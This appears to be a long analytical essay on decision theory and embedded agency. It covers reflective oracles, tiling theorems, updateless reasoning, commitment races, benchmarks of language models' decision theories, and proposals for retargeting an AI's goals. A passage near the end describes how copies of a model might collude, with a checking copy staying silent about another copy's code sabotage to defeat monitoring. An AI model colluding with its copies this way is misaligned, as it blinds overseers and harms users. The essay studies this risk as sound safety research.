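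An agent asks a question of this kind when it considers what would happen if its own program gave a different output. A logical inductor may well have reasonable beliefs about such questions while they are still open, but nobody has proved that it does. The counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem therefore remains undefined.

An agent can also trust its later beliefs without trusting its later decisions. The agent with the red and green buttons may correctly predict that it will press red in the other round, and press red now because of that prediction. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to connect the two kinds of trust. It sets out conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would approve successors like itself, and reports that a logical inductor meets some of them in the limit, though the rest would have to be met by other means.

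### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from self-reference. A program can query a predictor about the program's own next output and then output the opposite, which makes any definite prediction false.

The solution is an imaginary device, the reflective oracle, that sometimes answers at random. It takes questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", including questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer.

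Suppose the contrary program asks whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, and let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program outputs 1 only after a no, so it does so with probability 1 − x. There are three possibilities:

- If 1 − x is more than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then x = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then x = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
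- If 1 − x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. Then x = 1/2, and everything is consistent.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer all questions of this kind consistently. As in logical induction, the proof relies on a fixed point. The probabilities of the oracle's answers determine how the programs would behave, and that behavior determines which answers would be correct. In a reflective oracle, this leads back to the original probabilities. The correct answer jumps from no to yes as the program's probability passes p, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. But the oracle may give any mixture of answers at the jump itself, and a more general theorem by Shizuo Kakutani covers that case. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) contains a version of this proof.

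With such an oracle, agents can reason about one another as ordinary parts of the environment. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic players that know each other's programs cannot both predict the other correctly, since the loser would switch. Players that use the oracle each choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that, in general, agents that use the oracle to follow causal decision theory play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The oracle also removes the difficulty that two AIXI agents have with each other, because each agent can consider worlds that contain another oracle user.

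However, two identical oracle agents would both defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma, since mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium. They have no trouble with self-reference, but they defect because they follow causal decision theory, which the designers chose separately. A theorist who thinks the twins should cooperate still has to argue for a different rule.

The oracle also makes the theory much less realistic. Fallenstein and colleagues assume a perfect reasoner that can deduce the exact result of every action in any given possible world. They also assume that the laws of physics have access to the same oracle as the agent. No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers. The closest alternative is a limit-computable version, in which a program produces a series of guesses that converges on the right answers, without any indication of how close it has come. Demski called reflective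 oracles "basically unrealistic" for embedded agents. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* rules them out in advance, because the theory Wentworth wants must not rely on oracles or on proofs that something exists without a way to find it.

An agent with a reflective oracle can be part of its world, but it is not smaller than that world, because its models are complete simulations of possible worlds. Theorists could therefore solve a version of the self-reference problem without an account of abstraction, but only for agents that don't need to abstract.

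### Tiling results

Research on tiling starts from trust. Of the three theorems that Demski and colleagues sketch, the last is the most informative, because the agent does not have to know what it will do later. It knows only that it will follow a certain rule, which is to pick whichever response looks best from the point of view it had before any observations. The theorem says that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument runs as follows:

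1. Suppose the agent could rewire itself to force a particular response later. By a fairness assumption, this is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire itself when it would have given that response anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of responses, one now and one later.
3. The agent is assumed to expect at least as much from the later response its own rule will select as from the best pair.
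4. It also knows that it will follow the rule, so this expectation is simply the value of its best ordinary action now.

Rewiring is therefore never better than acting normally. The proof also assumes that each modification changes only one response and that the agent is sure its separate choices will fit together.

The third step is the hardest to justify. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They concede that this almost violates the principle that an agent must judge a smarter successor without predicting what it will do.

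*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace this foresight with learning. It first shows that errors do not build up. If the agent's estimate in the third step is too low by at most ε, then no modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The agent then faces the same choices many times and learns what each pair of responses is worth, and its average error shrinks toward zero. The main version assumes that the agent's response in one situation carries no information about its response in another. This is a strong assumption for the two buttons, where one program makes both choices. The alternatives are to assume that one response is best whatever the agent does elsewhere, or to require the agent to explore.

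James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) shows that a program that accepts only successors it can prove safe cannot prove itself safe. Its self-trust is restored if it instead looks for a proof that a safety proof will exist in the future, which is similar to the first repair that Weaver considered.

The agents in these theorems do use abstraction in a broad sense. "My successor will follow this rule" leaves out nearly everything about the successor and keeps what the agent needs to decide whether to trust it. But the theorists supplied that summary themselves. They did not need a general account of which summaries to use or how an agent would find them.

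### The trouble with early beliefs

Demski and colleagues hoped to make their third theorem realistic by giving the agent a logical inductor's beliefs, and they explain why this does not yet work. Their agents are updateless, so they rely on the beliefs they started with. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor flips a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads.

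Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. If heads has probability h, the policy is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11, or about 91%.

Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of the coin. A logical inductor's beliefs improve with time, but its initial beliefs can be almost anything. If it started with a 95% probability that the digit counts as heads, it would refuse to pay, and if it started with 50%, it would pay. Neither probability would come from reasoning about pi, so the agent has little reason to be bound by the decision. But if it waits until it has calculated the digit, it is no longer updateless.

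Demski and colleagues suggest several further conditions on the agent's beliefs. One is Sam Eisenstat's version of logical induction, in which changes of belief again follow the standard rules of probability. They conjecture that some combination of these conditions will allow a good tiling theorem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto did not yield a tiling theorem, and it produced a version of updateless decision theory that they do not consider very good. So nearly nine years after logical induction appeared, researchers were still looking for what to add to it so that it could support decisions.

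Demski's *Coherent Care*, written in preparation for the next tiling theorem, treats this need for starting beliefs as a drawback of updateless decision theory. For any suitable decision problem, the theory gives a best way of deciding, but only if someone supplies the right starting beliefs for that problem. It is unclear what starting beliefs a real agent should have, including which mathematical truths it should already know.

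Demski also wants the next results to cover agents whose ontology changes from one decision to the next. This seems important for trust between people and AI systems, which may not use the same concepts. It is also much harder to say what an agent initially believed about a question it could not yet express. The results on natural latents concern translation between different models of the world, so Wentworth and Lorell were already working on a problem that has now come up in the research on trust.

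### The learning-theoretic program

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic program begins with agents that learn. It measures them by regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best available policy would have gotten. *Theory*, a page of the Shallow Review survey, describes the program's goal as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and the AIs we want and that defines what it means for two agents to be aligned.

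Like Wentworth, Kosoy starts from the fact that an agent is too small to hold a complete model of its world. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the others. The agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open and picks the action with the best worst case. It can do well if one of its partial hypotheses is true, even when it cannot represent the whole environment. Kosoy and colleagues have proved limits on regret for several classes of such hypotheses.

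The same method handles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The agent considers a world where box B is full and one where it is empty. The theory treats any outcome that contradicts the prediction as infinitely good, so it can never be the worst case. If the agent takes only box B, an empty box would contradict the prediction, so the worst case is $1,000,000. If it takes both, a full box would contradict the prediction, so the worst case is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box. In 2026, researchers built a small working version of this agent. It chose the more profitable strategy in Newcomb's problem and had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment with this kind of open-ended uncertainty.

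Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism extends the theory to agents without fixed channels for input and output. Each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a given world is running. The agent finds itself in the world by looking for its own program among them. Wentworth set a very similar requirement in his 2019 post, that an agent be able to recognize its own computations. An odd limitation of the original version is that running an extra computation can never make things worse by the agent's standards, so the agent cannot simply want something not to happen.

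A partial hypothesis is an abstraction in the broad sense, because it omits most of the world and keeps enough to support a guarantee. Kosoy's work is therefore some evidence that a theory of small agents in large worlds needs partial models. The work does not rely on natural latents or on any claim that different minds converge on the same summaries. But *Theory* also lists translating between the program's ontology and ours among its goals. The agent's goals are about computations, while people care about trees and friends, so the pointers problem still has to be solved at the end.

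### The prerequisite claim and the derivation claim

These theories count against a strict reading of Wentworth's claim, in which a theory of abstraction has to come first. Researchers who had no such theory still showed how agents can trust themselves, predict one another consistently and have a reason not to modify themselves.

The claim is more plausible on a more limited reading. Wentworth is concerned with solving the problems well for agents smaller than their worlds, and most of the results rest on idealizations that such agents cannot meet. Some of these idealizations, such as a logical inductor's arbitrary early beliefs, have nothing to do with abstraction. Others do, including the fixed list of observations in the tiling theorems and the oracle agents' use of models as large as the world. A theory of abstraction therefore seems necessary to apply the theorems to real machines but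 not to discover them, so if that is right, researchers have no reason to delay work on self-reference.

These theories give less support to the derivation claim. Logical induction shows that a theory can yield more than its designers required, so Wentworth's hope is not naive. But it yielded good beliefs, and the puzzles are about choices. In every case here where an agent chooses, the theorists supplied the decision rule, whether it was causal, updateless or based on the worst case. Nobody has yet produced a comparable result for abstraction, which would be a theorem, derived from something like natural latents, about what an agent should expect from an action it will not take or about when it should approve a successor.

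## Whether the remaining decision puzzles matter

If theorists always have to supply the decision rule themselves, the derivation claim is hard to defend. Wentworth's program could still succeed if the choice of rule makes little difference to safety, which is the unimportance claim. Wentworth has said less in support of this claim than one might expect.

### What Wentworth has said

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* allows that some ways of handling copies of an agent may produce more utility than others. It calls this a decision theory question and "not a necessary prerequisite for a theory of embedded agency". That is a remark about the order of work, and it doesn't imply that the question is unimportant.

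In December 2021, Wentworth came closer to claiming that the remaining decision puzzles are unimportant. In the discussion below his first plan, he compared studying what an ideal agent ought to do (the prescriptive approach) with studying what real agents have in common (the descriptive approach). He thought the prescriptive approach overlooks important things. One of his examples was the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake on a repeated bet.

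Suppose a bettor has a 60% chance of winning each round, and either gains or loses the amount staked. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of avoiding ruin for 20 rounds is about 0.004%. Under the Kelly criterion, the bettor stakes 20% of their wealth each round, and their wealth typically grows by about 2% a round. Demski had argued that the criterion is not a principle of how agents ought to bet. The criterion still describes the bettors an observer is likely to find with money after a long time.

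Wentworth saw no sign of the opposite failure, in which a descriptive approach misses a key principle. He knew of philosophical arguments that this happens, but did not expect them to "cash out into any significant technical problem for agency/alignment". He compared them to arguments about solipsism, the idea that only one's own mind exists.

Wentworth made this remark in parentheses and did not argue for it. It does not mention Newcomb's problem, copies or self-trust, and it applies to the decision puzzles only if they depend on principles that a study of real agents would miss. He doubted that one kind of philosophical argument would cause technical trouble, but he did not make the general claim that the remaining decision puzzles are harmless.

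The general claim is still a reasonable bet. People run companies and hospitals, and engineers have built very capable AI systems, without settling Newcomb's problem.

### Dai's list of open problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), takes the puzzles much more seriously. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai suggested that MIRI had made a mistake by presenting functional decision theory, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Dai thought the theory might have interested more philosophers if MIRI had presented it as evidence that the subject was harder than anyone had realized. There used to be one major open problem, the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Dai now listed seven, knew of no definitive solution to any of them, and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

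Two years later, Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* still included decision theory, along with the way bargaining interacts with logical uncertainty.

A theory of abstraction could plausibly settle any problem on the 2023 list that needs only more precise concepts. Some of the problems may also require someone to make a choice, such as which prior (the probabilities an agent starts with) to use or how to divide the gains from cooperation.

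### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts the agent would have paid after heads. An updateless agent pays after heads because, before the flip, the policy of paying had an expected value of $45.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* describes such an agent as acting as though there were no fact about which of its possible situations it is in. Even after seeing the coin, the agent still gives equal weight to the heads world and the tails world.

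Most people would sign a binding contract to pay if they could do so before the flip. An updateless agent behaves as if it had signed one.

The difficulty is that the agent must give weight to worlds it can see it is not in. Suppose there might have been a rival predictor who gives $100 to any agent that would refuse the mugger. Let m be the agent's starting probability of a world with the mugger, and n its starting probability of a world with the rival. A policy of paying is worth 45m dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100n dollars, so the agent should pay only if m is more than about 2.2 times n. An ordinary agent can ignore the rival once it meets the mugger, but an updateless agent's choice still depends on how likely the rival seemed at the start.

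A better theory of concepts might help the agent decide whether the predictor has really modeled it, but it would not supply m and n. The mathematics of natural latents takes a probability distribution as given and describes the summaries that fit it. Two agents could understand every concept in the story perfectly and still disagree about paying because they started with different probabilities. The problem gets worse when a digit of pi replaces the coin, and Dai reports that the most obvious way of extending updatelessness to mathematical facts has not clearly worked.

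No one expects AI systems to meet this predictor. But a government that refuses to pay ransoms is in a similar position. Once kidnappers have taken a hostage, paying may look better than refusing, but the policy is worth having because kidnappers who expect a refusal have less reason to take hostages.

### Commitment races

A ransom policy works only if the other side takes it into account. When both sides can make commitments, they may enter a commitment race, in which each tries to commit before the other does.

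Suppose two AI systems have to divide $100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. If one irrevocably demands $90, the other does best by accepting $10. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit to $90, both get nothing.

Dai points out that the race extends into logical time. If the agents can predict each other, the order in which they act may not matter. One agent might commit to $90 after very little thought, before considering what the other will do. A more careful agent that predicts this commitment is in the same position as if it had received the demand in writing. Thinking harder about the other agent can therefore be a disadvantage.

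An updateless agent could defend itself with a policy of refusing anything less than $50, whatever it learns. Suppose a fraction r of its possible opponents would predict the agent's policy and adapt to it, while the rest have blindly committed to demanding $90. The adaptable ones demand $50 from an agent that would refuse less, and $90 from an agent that would give in. Refusing is then worth 50r dollars on average and giving in is worth $10, so refusing is better if r is more than 20%. The fraction r is another starting probability that the agent has to get from somewhere.

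The defense also assumes that an even split is fair, but many bargains have no obvious midpoint. Suppose two AI systems that work for different companies must agree on one of three plans or gain nothing.

| Plan | Gain to A | Gain to B | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| **2** | 9 | 5 | 14 | 45 |
| **3** | 12 | 3 | 15 | 36 |

A rule of equal gains selects plan 1. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of the gains, selects plan 2. A rule that maximizes the total gain selects plan 3. System A would like to commit to the largest total, and system B to equality. With a theory of abstraction, each system might learn exactly what the other means by "fair", which could prevent some conflicts, but they would still have to agree on a rule.

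Commitment races are also a problem for Wentworth's suggestion that researchers can deal with copies later. An AI that is unsure about Newcomb's problem can usually wait, but in a commitment race another agent may take advantage of the delay.

It is hard to know how often this would happen. The agents would have to predict each other well and make commitments they could not take back. People face similar incentives and usually bargain successfully anyway, partly because courts enforce agreements and partly because most human threats are reversible. AI systems might also have better ways of making binding agreements.

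### Is philosophy mostly a matter of precise concepts?

Wentworth discusses Dai's broader concern in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, where he names Dai as one of the people who think alignment depends mainly on metaphilosophy, the question of how to do philosophy better.

He illustrates the concern with the example of a person who believes they love something that makes them miserable. The person praises an AI for providing it, and training strengthens the AI's tendency to provide more. Further feedback doesn't help, because the person doesn't notice that anything is wrong. To avoid such mistakes, people have to get better at working out what they want. On this view, moral philosophy has a poor record at that, so people first need a better method.

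Wentworth replies that "something like 60-80% of philosophy", by which he means mainly analytic philosophy, consists of finding precise formal versions of intuitive concepts. A theory of abstraction would provide general tools for this work. He imagines a "pragmascope", a device for measuring which things in an environment are natural abstractions. Researchers would train a neural network on the environment, use the theory to find the parts of the network that match natural abstractions, and translate them into a form people can read.

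The percentage is a rough impression of philosophy as a whole, so a few puzzles cannot refute it. But Dai's list gives some idea of whether decision theory is in the part of philosophy that precise concepts would settle.

The puzzle that best fits Wentworth's claim is Dai's question of how people should reason about the links between their own decisions and those of others. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs, which makes such links a well-defined mathematical question, but people cannot read their own code. A good account of when two roughly known systems are running the same computation would provide most of the answer.

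Dai also asks how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions. Answering this takes more than a precise concept, because someone has to judge which decisions are reasonable, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about that.

Another item is anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe about one's own place in the world. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. "Thirders" think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of one third, and "halfers" think one half.

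Suppose at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the most money in total, she should pay up to about 67 cents, because she buys two winning tickets after tails and only one losing ticket after heads. If she cares about the average result per waking, she should pay no more than 50 cents. According to UDT, the thirder and the halfer simply have different preferences. Dai asks whether that is correct and, if so, where the preferences come from. Defining "waking" precisely would not settle whether she should care about the total or the average.

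The same difficulty affects indexical values, which refer to "me", "here" or "now". Suppose someone is about to copy an agent that cares only about its own income. One copy will choose between keeping $100 and giving the other copy $150. Before the copying, the agent has an equal chance of becoming either copy, so it prefers the gift, which is worth $75 to it on average, while keeping the money is worth $50. Afterwards, the copy with the choice would rather keep the $100. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents have no indexical values, but people seem to have them. A theory of abstraction might clarify what "me" refers to, but people would still have to decide whether to go on valuing it.

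Dai's remaining example is a population that consists mostly of updateless agents, with a few causal ones that nobody can identify. Pairs meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the twins' game: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0. If 90% of the population is updateless, those agents cooperate, because they would get only 1 each if they all defected. They average 2.7, while the causal agents defect and average 4.6.

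If the more successful type multiplies, the causal agents spread. Once fewer than a third of the population is updateless, the updateless agents do better by defecting too, and everyone gets a payoff of 1. A descriptive theory of selection could predict this decline, so it would explain part of the puzzle, but it would not settle whether the updateless agents had been wrong to cooperate.

The seventh item is a general complaint that game theory becomes more confusing under UDT. Of the others, only the question about people without source code looks mainly like a problem of imprecise concepts. The rest also involve concepts that need clarifying, but clarifying them would still leave a choice about priors, preferences or fairness. So Wentworth could be right about most of philosophy even if decision theory falls largely in the other 20 to 40%.

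He might answer that these choices are themselves part of human values, so an AI that had learned those values would choose as people would want. This is plausible if people have settled views about bargaining and priors, or would reach them with time to reflect. Dai is less hopeful about the time available, suggesting in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by the progress of comparable fields such as metaethics. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, considers whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI systems might make important commitments before anyone could rely on their judgment about which to make.

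### Two trades that Alice and Bob refuse

One disagreement between Soares and Wentworth is a small test of whether a descriptive approach can miss an important principle. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. A market can pass up a sure gain because each trader has a veto, yet still avoid the circular preferences that would let someone exploit it.

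Soares reduced this to a market of two people, Alice and Bob. An alien offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers a trade in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both trades, each would be $2 better off.

Soares argued that sufficiently capable people would not let this happen. They could accept both trades and even things out with a side payment. If side payments were impossible, they could agree in advance to accept such trades before knowing whom each one would favor. With equal chances of losing $1 and gaining $3, each would expect to gain $1 per trade. Soares added that people who followed a theory like functional decision theory would not need to sign a contract.

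When Alice accepts a loss of $1, she is keeping to an agreement that looked good before she knew which trade was coming. An updateless agent does the same when it pays the mugger in counterfactual mugging.

According to Soares, Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, although it took several attempts to get the point across. Wentworth said that Soares's written version had not seriously misrepresented his views. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell argued that contracts of this kind tend to make a committee of agents behave more like a single agent with one utility function.

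The case counts somewhat against Wentworth's 2021 remark. His description of markets left out something that a theorist would quickly notice by asking what Alice and Bob ought to do. But real traders write contracts, so a closer study of markets might also have corrected the mistake. Many groups fail to make such agreements because negotiation is costly or their members do not trust one another. For those groups, Wentworth's original description may be more accurate.

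MIRI's reason for studying decision theory fits this kind of mistake. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, said in 2018 that the puzzles are signs of a deeper confusion about good reasoning, and Demski and Garrabrant gave much the same reason a year later. A theorist who cannot say why Alice should accept the first trade may also misjudge what a group of capable AI systems will do.

### How researchers test language models

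Researchers can now check how AI systems handle these problems. In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that has since become DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety group Redwood Research. DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test understanding, for example by asking what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation. Random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 ask what the model itself would do or which view it favors.

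In the original study, models that understood decision theory better also agreed more often with evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Both understanding and agreement with the evidential theory rose when a model used more computation to answer. A later comparison found a stronger pattern among Anthropic's models, where the correlation between understanding and rejecting causal answers was 0.97, than among OpenAI's, where it was about 0.5. The reason is unknown, but one suggestion is that Anthropic's models learned from more text by people who favor taking one box.

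DTBench scores agreement only with causal and evidential decision theory, and functional decision theory usually gives the evidential answer. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly considered functional decision theory or a close relative. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional decision theory gave the evidential answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory gave the causal answer, and it chose that answer in 10.

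One of those 12 involved a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends a company a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal that will cost $150 million and the company will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying would mean there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But if the chance of a scandal is 1%, a company that always refuses loses $1.5 million on average. A company that always pays loses that amount and also pays $100 million in the 99% of cases without a scandal, for an average loss of $100.5 million. Functional decision theory compares the two policies and recommends refusing.

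Mythos 5 refused, but it recognized the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of the test may have influenced the result. Anthropic also had no expert labels for what functional decision theory recommends on each question.

Emery Cooper's analysis gives another reason for caution. Cooper examined 17 questions on which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, excluding some that mix several issues. On 13 of them, functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential theory, so a preference for functional decision theory cannot explain why the model departed from the evidential answer on those questions.

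### Whether capable models settle on one theory

The strongest models can be very consistent when researchers ask them directly which decision theory they prefer. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. But the wording of a prompt can matter a lot. In an informal test by someone else, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the standard wording and one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

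The amounts of money can matter too. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) reports that seven leading models from early 2026 all took one box. When the author reduced the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models switched to taking both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth $990.99 on average and taking both is worth $1,010.01, so an evidential agent should switch as well. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Switching is therefore consistent with reasoning from principle, although the post suggests otherwise. The Grok model calculated the same averages as DeepSeek's and still took one box, which is harder to defend on either theory.

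The experiment with Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model, is better evidence about how firmly models hold these views, because it changed those views through training. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The experimenters generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how well it would do against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

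Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer is paired with 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages about 0.47 points. A defecting answer is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. Training therefore strengthens defection, although all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. The method rewards each answer for what it gains while the other answers stay fixed, which is how a causal decision theorist evaluates an action.

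After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. The model's views also depended on the question. Before training, it never said that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 samples. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favor cooperation, recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it answered no every time.

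The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect efficiently, and they do not know how large it would be in ordinary training. The result does show that a developer could change a model's decision theory unintentionally. Greater capability seems to make models less inclined toward causal decision theory, but training can push them back toward it, so it would be unwise to assume that capable models will all settle on the same theory by themselves.

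### Copies that work together

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a figure, from 0% to 100%, for their similarity to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, and not at all at 100%. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout. The models' written reasoning suggests that the ones that cooperated did so mostly out of self-interest. They expected a similar player to make the same choice, and rarely mentioned the pair's total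 payoff.

Some models also cooperated for bad reasons. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the similarity score even when Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. These models had a rule for dealing with similar agents but were poor at judging which similarities matter. A better theory of abstraction could help here, since the mistake is about which facts are relevant to the other player's choice.

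Questions about copies have become more practical since 2019. Many copies of one model now work in teams, and Kundu and colleagues note that agents in strategic interactions often run on the same model family. Cooperation among such agents can benefit users, but they might also collude against users or other people.

Anthropic gives a related reason for testing models on decision theory. Models that favor evidential reasoning may cooperate with one another without communicating, which could help honest copies of a model work together but could also make it harder to use copies of a model to monitor it. Suppose a company has one copy write code and another check it for sabotage. If both copies had a goal the company did not intend, a causal reasoner in the checking role might still report the sabotage to earn a reward. An evidential reasoner might stay silent because it expects its copies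 to do the same for it.

This is the best reason to doubt that the remaining puzzles are unimportant, and it doesn't depend on which decision theory is correct. Developers can measure how a model treats its copies and can partly train that behavior, so they may be able to manage the risk without resolving the philosophical dispute. They would still have to decide how they want copies to treat one another, even if the model understands the concept "copy".

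## The objection that the hard part is aiming an AI at a goal

Developers who know what they want from an AI still have to make the AI pursue it. Some alignment researchers think this is the main obstacle, ahead of both abstraction and decision theory. Wentworth's plans include a step for it, which he calls "retarget the search".

### Retargeting the search

A navigation app stores its destination separately from its method for finding routes, so a driver can enter a new address without changing the method. Wentworth hopes powerful neural networks will have a similar structure.

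He made the proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that people often outlined a complicated alignment scheme and then added that good interpretability tools would make it work much better. Wentworth suggested using the tools to change the AI's goal directly. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* breaks this into steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever it should aim at, such as human values, corrigibility or the user's intention.
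2. Find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to achieve goals.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it aims at the concept.

A theory of abstraction would help mainly with the first step. The other two steps require a search process that works about as well on a new goal as on the old one.

The chess program Stockfish shows how that can fail. It searches through possible moves, so in principle a programmer could make it search for something other than a win, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. But Stockfish also relies on specialized shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win. These would not help it keep pawns, and someone would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. The edited program would run, but it would pursue its new goal much less skillfully than it pursued winning.

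Defenders of retargeting reply that a general-purpose search could work out shortcuts for each new problem, or use ones that suit almost any problem. The search would also break the goal into smaller goals, so the programmer would not have to.

*Highlights* summarizes an exchange in which Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, told Wentworth that retargeting was an interesting baseline but doubted that the AI systems that matter will contain a search of this kind. Shah also objected that retargeting needs very good interpretability tools, while some of the complicated schemes can use poor ones. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and even a crude tool might let one of them show that the other is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting needs better tools because a researcher with only a crude idea of where an AI's goal is stored can't safely rewrite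 it.

Wentworth answered the objection from time by arguing that partial progress on abstraction is worth having. Partial progress might improve monitoring or debate, but retargeting seems to need nearly all of the theory, which is a problem for his answer.

The method also came to depend more on the search process as Wentworth's views changed. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* describes the small adjustments he made to his research agenda when he stopped expecting to aim early systems directly at human values. He came to care slightly less about whether different minds store values in the same format, and slightly more about whether they develop the same methods for pursuing them.

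### Soares on aiming and the sharp left turn

Soares has written that the hard parts of alignment are "much more technical than moral". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that working out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. He says he does not think the technical problem is extraordinarily difficult in itself. Much of his pessimism comes from his impression that almost nobody is working on the most central challenges, such as "how to aim optimization".

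Soares develops the complaint in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), where he examines whether a range of research proposals address what he calls the sharp left turn. This is the point at which an AI's abilities become general and start to improve quickly across many fields. He expects alignment to carry over to the new situations much less well than ability, so he thinks the turn is likely to break many of the properties that had kept the system safe.

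One reason to expect this difference is that experience can correct an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its goals. If an AI has a false theory of chemistry, its experiments will fail, but all its plans may succeed even if it has the wrong goal.

Soares shares Wentworth's hope of understanding the concepts that many minds converge on, though he objects to one of Wentworth's theorems. This understanding could help researchers say precisely what they want an AI to aim at and recognize that target inside the AI. By Soares's standard, they would still need to know how to build an AI whose thinking can be aimed, and how to keep it aimed as its abilities grow.

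A complete decision theory would describe how an agent should pursue its goal, including in Newcomb's problem, but an agent could follow the theory perfectly while pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

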